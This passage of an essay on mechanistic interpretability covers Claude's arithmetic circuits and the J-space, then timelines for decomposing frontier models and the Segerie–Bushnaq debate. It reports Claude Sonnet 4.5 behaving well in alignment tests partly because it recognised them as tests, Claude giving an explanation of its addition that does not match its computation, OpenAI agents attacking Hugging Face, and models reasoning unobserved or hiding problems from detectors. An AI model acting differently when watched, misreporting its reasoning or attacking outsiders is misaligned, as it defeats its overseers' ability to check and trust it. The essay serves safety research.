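The patterns even become roughly discrete, although the network is continuous. Gurnee and colleagues fed the model mixtures of two country names, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In the early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. In this case, at least, training has produced something close to a discrete variable, which partly answers Wei Dai's objection to reverse compilation that networks are continuous and code is discrete.

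### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The network has to carry out each `+` and `*` in the calculation above somehow. Ameisen and colleagues traced one addition in detail by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "calc: 36+59=". They also recorded how strongly each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they know when each feature is active for every such sum.

One path in the model works out the last digit exactly, while others estimate the size of the answer with low or moderate precision. This is different from the method taught in school.

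| Step | Result for 36 + 59 | Could it be code? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the last digits | 6 and 9 | Yes, `a % 10` and `b % 10` |
| Look up the last digit of the sum | 5 | Yes, a table with 100 entries |
| Estimate the sizes of the two numbers | About 36 and about 60 | Only as numerical response curves |
| Estimate the sum | About 92 | Only as a numerical table |
| Combine the paths | 95 | Yes, by adding up scores for each possible answer, with learned constants |
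| Bring the two numbers to the "=" sign | Both numbers available | Unknown, because the graph freezes attention |
| Recognise that the text calls for addition | Addition | Unknown |

The lookup table is there because a single feature cannot recognise a sum in one step. A feature adds up the signals from the two numbers and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose it has a threshold of 0 and has to recognise sums equal to 5, so it must respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. Write *f* for the signal from the first number and *g* for the signal from the second. Then

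[*f*(1) + *g*(4)] + [*f*(2) + *g*(3)] = [*f*(1) + *g*(3)] + [*f*(2) + *g*(4)].

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The network therefore needs intermediate features for particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9.

It is tempting to condense all this into a short program:

```
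ones  = ONES_TABLE[a % 10][b % 10]      # 5
rough = estimate(a, b)                  # about 92
return the number nearest to rough that ends in ones
```

For 36 and 59, this program gives 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. But the program and the network respond differently to interventions. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98. The 8 is what 9 + 9 would give, which fits the idea of a separate path for the last digit. The short program would return 88, which is closer than 98 to the estimate of 92. When the researchers instead suppressed the features for the final 9, Claude answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. A faithful program would need the actual strengths of the rough and moderately precise features, and would look more like a table of scores than a three-line program.

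In a 2024 analysis of neurons, Nikankin and colleagues had called this style of arithmetic a "bag of heuristics". The name fits because no single feature adds two numbers. Several imprecise features together determine the answer, much as the circles did in the network that learned modular addition. But the heuristics are better organised than the name implies. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also becomes active in tables of astronomical measurements, where a period begins in minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes. It is also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995, because adding 36 to 1959 gives the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature in the citation with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Many parts of the model therefore use the same addition table, as parts of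 a program call a shared subroutine. This is more reuse than you would expect from the patchwork of brittle fragments that Chollet describes.

When asked how it had got 95, Claude answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for that conversation contained the same rough and exact paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues think that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to do it. A program based on Claude's explanation would be short and readable, but it would not describe how Claude computed the sum.

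### Curves and fractured structure

Code with named variables fits other findings less well. Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue a text with lines of fixed width, which requires it to keep track of how many characters the current line already has. In 2025, Gurnee and others at Anthropic found that the model represents this count as a position on a curve that winds through several dimensions. Attention heads rotate the curve to compare the count with the width of the line. A programmer would write

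```
if count + len(word) > width: start_new_line()
```

which does the same job but leaves out the curve and the rotation. One could still write those out as numerical code, as researchers did for the circles in modular addition. The result would have a clear geometric meaning but few discrete steps.

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) report a more discouraging case. They studied small networks that draw a picture by taking the coordinates of each point and returning its colour. Some came from a website where people had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures, and these produced nearly identical outputs but were organised differently inside. In a bred network that draws a skull, changing one weight might open the mouth and leave the rest of the face intact. Similar changes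 in a trained network distorted the picture in ways with no simple description. The researchers call the trained networks' structure fractured and entangled, meaning that the network handles one regularity in several unconnected places and mixes up things that should be independent.

This is good evidence that a network can produce a correct output without having orderly parts, even when an orderly network for the same output exists. It is weak evidence about language models, because each of these networks learned only one picture, and nothing in its training rewarded a general concept of a mouth. A language model must handle addition in calculations, citations and tables, so training can reward it for building one addition table and reusing it.

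### One model, two kinds of processing

A model could contain both kinds of structure, and Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving Sonnet 4.5 tasks that use the same information in different ways. In one experiment, they gave it a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence among the Spanish ones.

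The counting task gave the same result. The researchers changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties. When the model had to state the length of a line, it answered 65 instead of 46, and when it had to give the first letter of that number, it answered S instead of F. But when it only had to continue the text, it broke the line in the same place as before, and no numbers had appeared in the lens. So the model uses one representation of the count, which behaves like a variable, to answer questions, and another to break lines.

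These experiments covered only 8 passages for language and 11 for counting, but they are still the best reason to think that the two sets of findings mostly describe different tasks, or different levels of one task. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the order of the steps is program-like, while each addition may well consist of parallel estimates and tables, as 36 + 59 does. A program for the whole calculation would have readable top-level code that calls long numerical subroutines. Chollet's design has the same layout, with discrete programs that may call trained networks, although in the language model, training put both inside one network.

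The findings conflict over how general the program-like level is. If the J-space held true variables, a swap should work for every value and every function, but at normal strength it fails in more than half of the trials across functions. The methods also favour concepts that people can name, because the lens can only find those that correspond to single tokens, and Lindsey and colleagues say they chose successful cases. Researchers would therefore make much the same discoveries in a model with many irregular mechanisms and a few tidy ones.

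It is also unclear in advance which tasks use the J-space. Suppressing its ten strongest patterns at every token hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements, but badly damaged translation, summaries and answers to open trivia questions. Gurnee and colleagues accept that one could define a task as automatic if suppression hardly affects it. That would make the claim that flexible thinking uses the J-space partly circular, so researchers would need to predict the results for new tasks before testing them.

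### How large the unexplained part is

The J-space is a small part of the model by the usual measure, which is how much of the variation in the activations it explains. It never explains more than 10%, and a sparse autoencoder that explained so little would be considered a failure. The J-space typically holds about 25 active patterns at once.

The 2026 experiments show that this measure can be very misleading. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the pattern for a concept such as a sport or an animal and split it into the part inside the J-space, which made up 6–7% of the variation, and the part outside. They asked the model to think of an item in some category, then swapped part of that item's pattern for another item's before the model answered. Swapping the part inside the J-space brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside,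 scaled to the same size. On questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the part inside changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the part outside. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space. An explanation that covers a tenth of the activations can therefore account for most of their effect on one kind of behaviour.

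In the same experiments, suppressing the J-space made the model fail almost completely at questions that need two steps of reasoning, but changed its predictions much less at most positions in ordinary text. Anthropic says that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and using correct grammar. Many of the features outside it handle syntax and bookkeeping. A program written from the J-space alone could identify the spider but would lack the processing needed to complete the sentence.

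Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, whose insides outsiders cannot inspect. Outsiders can try the methods on other models, using software Anthropic released for drawing attribution graphs of models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The published results are also limited to models from 2024 and 2025. The share of successful swaps on two-step questions rose from 54% in Haiku 4.5 to 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and was also 70% in the larger Opus 4.5. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that the program-like part becomes harder to find as models of this generation grow.

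## Whether decomposition could come before superintelligence

The methods that found program-like parts in Claude are improving, but the models are improving too. Whether anyone could decompose a frontier model in time depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive and how fast interpretability is catching up. Researchers regularly measure capabilities, although they disagree about what the measurements imply. There is no agreed measure of progress on decomposition, only a few stated targets and some thinly traded forecasting questions.

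### How fast capabilities are growing

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). METR later cut recent values by up to 20%. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026, and METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

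In the January figures, this time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) gives 4 to 4.5 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about four. If a horizon of 16 hours doubled every four months, it would reach 160 hours, or about a month of work, in 13 months.

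The AI laboratories give the earliest dates. Anthropic says that if the trend holds, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. Chollet thinks today's methods are the wrong ones but still expects general AI by about 2030.

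The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts, got much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

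These forecasts are about different things, and none is about superintelligence. An automated researcher might lead to superintelligence within months, or further progress might take years of experiments and chip production. Still, researchers who want to decompose a model before then may have as little as two or three years, or more than twenty.

### Targets for interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), it would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, as an MRI scan is for people. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive years earlier, as soon as 2026 or 2027.

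The 2027 target is not due yet, and reaching it would not require a decomposition, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the rest of the body works. A decomposition would have to go much further. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the features, and a decomposition would also have to describe the connections between them.

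Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still had large errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Models often compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes ablations hard to interpret. Modern models also work through long chains of thought and use tools, so an explanation of how a model picks one token covers little of what it does. Networks built to be readable showed no sign of becoming efficient enough for frontier models.

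The team now chooses a practical problem, finds a measurable version of it in current models and tries the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never misbehaved in the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers found a direction for this awareness by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted that direction during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better.

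Google DeepMind concedes that full reverse engineering might succeed with more time and investment, and calls it one bet among several. Its decision depends partly on timing, because the team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and especially values work that would help if general AI arrived in two to five. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised Nanda's view more bluntly, writing that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead".

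One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can plan the most important discoveries this way. Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance what their theories would be good for, let alone promised results within ten years. The objection is fair for science in general, but it gives little reassurance to anyone who thinks superintelligence is only three years away.

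In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defends the full aim. He compares practical methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works, which gives no warning of when it will break again. He wants knowledge that carries over to future AI, which will probably differ a great deal from current models. He also sees progress. In 2022, the best-known circuit in GPT-2, for working out which of two people receives something, contained over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the ordinary neurons. Circuits in the sparse models use about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because OpenAI trained those models to be easy to read.

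Gao says that every existing interpretability technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. One strict test replaces a model's activations with ones predicted from the written explanations, then checks whether the model still performs as well. He gives no dates, but suggests that the next milestone be a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which could then teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

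A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that the goal makes sense. The commenter argued that a person cannot hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that answering even one question about the model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in it. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than practical methods do, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. Another commenter thought existing approaches could make progress with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour.

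### What forecasting questions count as success

Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, has hosted several questions about reverse engineering neural networks. The questions' criteria are useful because whoever wrote them had to decide what would count as reverse engineering a network.

Manifold's *Will researchers extract a novel program from the weights of an LLM* comes closest to extraction. It required a technique, by the end of 2025, that could translate some algorithm from the weights of a language model with more than 50 billion parameters into a language such as C or Python. A program that the model wrote in its output would not count. The extracted program did not have to work as it did inside the model, and nobody had to understand it, but it had to run on a computer no more powerful than the model needs. The programs that Huang and colleagues extracted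 are readable and were tested for faithfulness, but they came from tiny networks.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky set a different test. On Manifold, he asked whether anyone would, by the end of 2026, find a representation inside a language model whose meaning and structure were unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Researchers had found where the model GPT-J stored the Eiffel Tower's location and changed it to Rome. Yudkowsky did not count this, since programmers had long been able to write `in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome)`. GPT-J could also give directions to the tower from Berlin, and nobody had found out how. Researchers mostly find what they already know how to look for, and his question addresses this weakness in the evidence. But a single unfamiliar representation would pass his test, even if the rest of the model remained unexplained.

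A third question, Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, covers the whole model. GPT-2 counts as solved when researchers generally accept that they understand most of its internal computations well enough to explain and predict its behaviour from its components. The market price was 33% in April 2026, but only eight people had traded, so the figure reflects little more than a few opinions.

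Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) resolved at 14%, or about 28 problems, at the start of 2025. Nanda had published the list of 200 problems in December 2022, and by July 2023 it showed existing work on 12 of them. Despite the question's title, a problem counted if the list showed any work on it, even if it remained unsolved. Work that nobody added to the list did not count, so 14% could overstate how many problems were solved and understate how many were worked on.

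### The gap in size

A crude way to estimate the remaining time is to compare a frontier model with the largest network anyone has turned into a short program. Huang and colleagues' largest networks had roughly 3 million weights. Laboratories rarely publish the size of their best models, but if a frontier model has a trillion weights, it is about 330,000 times larger, or a little over 18 doublings.

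The Alignment Research Center applies a much stricter standard, by which there is much further to go. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest one that its researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and it would have to double in size about 35 times to reach a trillion.

Neither number has an established growth trend, so the doubling times in this table are assumptions. The shortest is the recent doubling time of METR's time horizons.

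| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million parameters | 6 years | 18 years | 37 years |
| 32 parameters | 12 years | 35 years | 70 years |

The frontier may also move. If the size that researchers can decompile doubles every *T<sub>D</sub>* years and frontier models double in size every *T<sub>F</sub>* years, the time needed to close a gap of *g* doublings is

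*t* = *g* / (1/*T<sub>D</sub>* − 1/*T<sub>F</sub>*).

Suppose decompilation starts with models of 3 million parameters, and frontier models double in size every two years. If the size of model that can be decompiled doubles every four months, decompilation would catch up in about 7 years, compared with 6 if frontier models stayed the same size. If it doubles every year, catching up would take 37 years instead of 18. If it doubles every two years, decompilation never catches up.

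If frontier models stopped growing, the size of network that researchers can decompile would still have to double about every six weeks to close the 18-doubling gap by the end of 2028. It would have to double about every two and a half months to meet Chollet's date of 2030, and every 15 months to meet the expert panel's date of 2050. If the fast forecasts are right, steady improvement in current methods would not be enough, and decomposition would need either a breakthrough or a great deal of automated labour.

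### Why parameter counts mislead

These figures are less precise than they look, because a network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard the network is to explain. Huang and colleagues extracted equivalent three-line programs from a small network and a much larger one that had learned the same task. The Alignment Research Center could not fully understand a network with only 432 parameters, despite substantial effort.

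That network reads ten numbers and reports the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy. Researchers worked out what some of its 16 neurons do. One holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how far the latest number exceeds it. After 3, 8 and 9, for example, the first would hold 8 and the second 1. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate, but they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to their own. The handmade network is a new solution to the task, and most of the original remains unexplained.

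The standards also differ. Huang and colleagues accept a program that matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. The Alignment Research Center wants an estimate of the network's accuracy derived from the structure of its weights, without running it on examples. Its researchers judge whether an explanation is complete by counting the bits of coincidence that remain. In a network with ten parameters that picks the smaller of two numbers, they checked the signs and rough sizes of the weights (14 bits), made four comparisons (4 bits), and found that two pairs of coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2,000 (22 bits), for a total of 40 bits. They consider the network understood because training plausibly had to supply about that much information to make it work.

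For the 432-parameter network, they have set the easier challenge of estimating its accuracy from the weights at least as well as testing it on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. They would consider even this a major breakthrough. Two readers made progress on the challenge. One found that the activations of four neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The center's researchers replied by asking whether such findings could yield the estimate they want.

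A large model could also be easier to explain than its size suggests. A trillion parameters may contain many copies of similar mechanisms, so that understanding one helps explain millions of weights, and storing facts uses parameters without adding new steps to the computation. The number of distinct mechanisms and how much they interact would be a better measure of the difficulty than size, but nobody knows that number for any capable language model.

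### AI systems as interpreters

Much of the work in interpretability is repetitive, and AI systems already do some of it. Anthropic uses a language model to label features, and Google DeepMind says that agents can now carry out some investigations of model behaviour. One person would need more than nine years to examine the 30 million features, but a thousand copies of a model working at the same speed would need less than four days.

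Labelling features is the easy part, though. On automated research in general, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gives a more sceptical assessment. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering needed to investigate the questions behind two unpublished papers, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

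The August figure covers all AI research, so it does not show that Claude can decompose a network, or even that interpretability is speeding up as much as other research. Automation works best when a computer can score each attempt, because agents can then try thousands of ideas and keep the best. Work on training better models can be scored this way throughout. Gao's strongest tests also produce a score, but when every method scores zero, an agent cannot use it to see which failed attempt came closest. The 432-parameter challenge would be a good early trial, since the network is public and anyone can calculate how accurate an estimate is.

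Automation would also speed up capabilities research, not just decomposition. If AI made all research ten times faster, 18 years of work on decomposition would take less than two, but superintelligence that was four years away would arrive in about five months. Decomposition would come first only if automation sped it up much more than it sped up capabilities research.

### Buying time by slowing down

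Slower frontier training would help more directly. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. In September, it paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pauses show that a laboratory can stop, but OpenAI stopped to contain its agents, and two weeks is short compared with the time in any row of the table.

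Amodei had proposed a longer slowdown in 2025. He argued that export controls on chips could give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it for interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He thought this could determine whether his AI scanner works in time. Without such a lead, he expected competition to make any slowdown practically impossible. Two extra years would make a difference to full decomposition only if the methods were already close, because at one doubling a year, those years would provide 2 of the 18 doublings.

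### Extracted algorithms could speed up AI

Success at decomposition might also make superintelligence arrive sooner. Interpretability findings have already improved AI systems, according to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for seeing what a vision network responds to, which led them to an image classifier that beat all others at the time. More recently, researchers used their knowledge of how attention heads copy earlier patterns in a text to design better state-space models, an alternative to transformers.

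A full decomposition could have much larger effects. One argument, from an online discussion, starts with the network that learned modular addition. Once researchers understood the network, a programmer could replace all its matrices with about three machine instructions that are faster and exact. An AI that could read its own weights might do the same for many of its abilities, and so become much more capable without another expensive training run.

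The other participant in that discussion thought arithmetic was a special case because people know exactly how to add, so there is nothing left to learn. Planning a journey or writing a poem depends on huge numbers of learned associations, which probably won't compress into anything more efficient than a network. A search procedure might become code, but the learned estimates of which options are promising would stay in the network. Fixed code also couldn't keep improving through training, as a network can.

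The second view fits the evidence from Claude better, since Claude uses lookup tables and rough estimates in parallel even to add 36 and 59. But if most of a model's ability is hard to write as short code, extraction won't give people a program they can read, and it won't speed up AI very much either. The shorter and clearer the extracted program, the more it would help both safety researchers and anyone trying to build a stronger system.

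### Segerie and Bushnaq on reverse engineering

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Lucius Bushnaq argued about this publicly in September 2023. Segerie, an AI safety researcher, had just published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Bushnaq worked on interpretability at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

Bushnaq agreed that most published interpretability was very bad. The modular-addition network was the only case where he thought researchers had probably found the real algorithm. But he thought good interpretability was feasible and need not take especially long. His main reason was that language models work on text they have never seen. A polynomial with as many coefficients as GPT-3 has parameters, 175 billion, could fit the training data, but it would be little more than a lookup table and would fail on anything new. Since GPT-3 does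 generalise, its algorithm must have a description much shorter than its weights. He supported this with singular learning theory, in which a network can be far simpler than its parameter count suggests.

As Furman later did, he compared interpreting a network to studying a computer chip at the wrong level. Researchers would first need a general way to translate the chip's transistor states into code, and could then study one program at a time. He expected a similar translation to exist for networks, and said it would not require knowing the algorithms in advance. He would count the effort a success if a person could write a decent language model in Python without training it.

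Segerie called this probably one of the best arguments he had heard for the feasibility of interpretability, but pointed out that even a short description may be impossible for humans to understand. The GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two names was already huge, and it did not explain all of the model's performance on that one task. Researchers studying the chess program AlphaZero had found concepts that people already knew, but no new ones. He thought it would be easier to have language models help write a replacement from scratch, just as a programmer may prefer to rewrite a confusing module rather than repair it.

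Bushnaq answered that neither people nor the AI systems of the time knew how to write GPT-3 by hand. An AI able to invent the missing algorithms would be roughly as intelligent as the systems he was afraid of, and people would have to trust it before they knew how to make it trustworthy. Segerie replied that this objection applies equally to using AI for reverse engineering. He was right, though the objection is weaker where people can check the result independently, as with a proof or a prediction about an intervention.

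Three years later, nobody has met Bushnaq's test, and no replacement of the kind Segerie preferred has matched GPT-3. Extraction from small networks has improved a good deal since 2023, which supports Bushnaq's claim that better methods were possible. His expectation that the work would not take particularly long looks weaker, because a network with 432 parameters still has not been fully explained. His argument from generalisation is also compatible with a program that is much shorter than the weights but still hundreds of gigabytes long.

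They agreed that understanding networks would also help people build stronger ones. Segerie worried that a version of GPT-5 written in C++ would be easy to optimise, and so more useful for capabilities than for safety. Bushnaq compared the knowledge to quantum mechanics, which made both lasers and atomic bombs possible. He thought the risk was worth taking because he saw no way to control something much smarter than people without understanding how it works.

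### Whether a partial decomposition would be enough

Bushnaq wanted to learn what a goal looks like inside a network, so that researchers could predict which goals a given kind of training would produce. That might not require decomposing the whole network, but it would require understanding the parts that set the model's aims, and nobody knows in advance which parts those are. He did not expect to find a component for lying, since a model could lie using the same general social skills it uses to be helpful. Segerie likewise thought deception might be spread too widely to locate.

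Segerie preferred to limit what the system can do unobserved. If models do their difficult reasoning in written English, people can monitor the text and break large tasks into small, checkable ones. This depends on the models not reasoning without writing it down, and researchers using the Jacobian lens have since found Claude carrying out several steps that way. But there were only a few steps, so monitoring may still catch long and complicated plans.

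Amodei argues that partial progress in interpretability is useful because each advance makes problems easier to find. The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that this is true for problems that exist, but showing that a model has no serious problem is much harder. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains one dangerous mechanism, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and that researchers always recognise it if they examine the right part. If they examine 3% of the model and find nothing, the chance falls only to 9.7%. If they examine half, it falls to about 5%, and if they examine 90%, to about 1%.

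Even this assumes that nothing pushes the dangerous mechanism into the parts of the model that researchers cannot read. If developers train a model until their tools no longer detect a problem, they may remove the problem, or they may teach the model to represent it in a way the tools miss. One commenter on Gao's essay considers this the main limit on partial methods, and thinks a deeper understanding would be harder to fool because researchers could correct the cause instead of suppressing the signal. A partial decomposition is therefore most useful when developers use it to investigate a model and don't train on the results.
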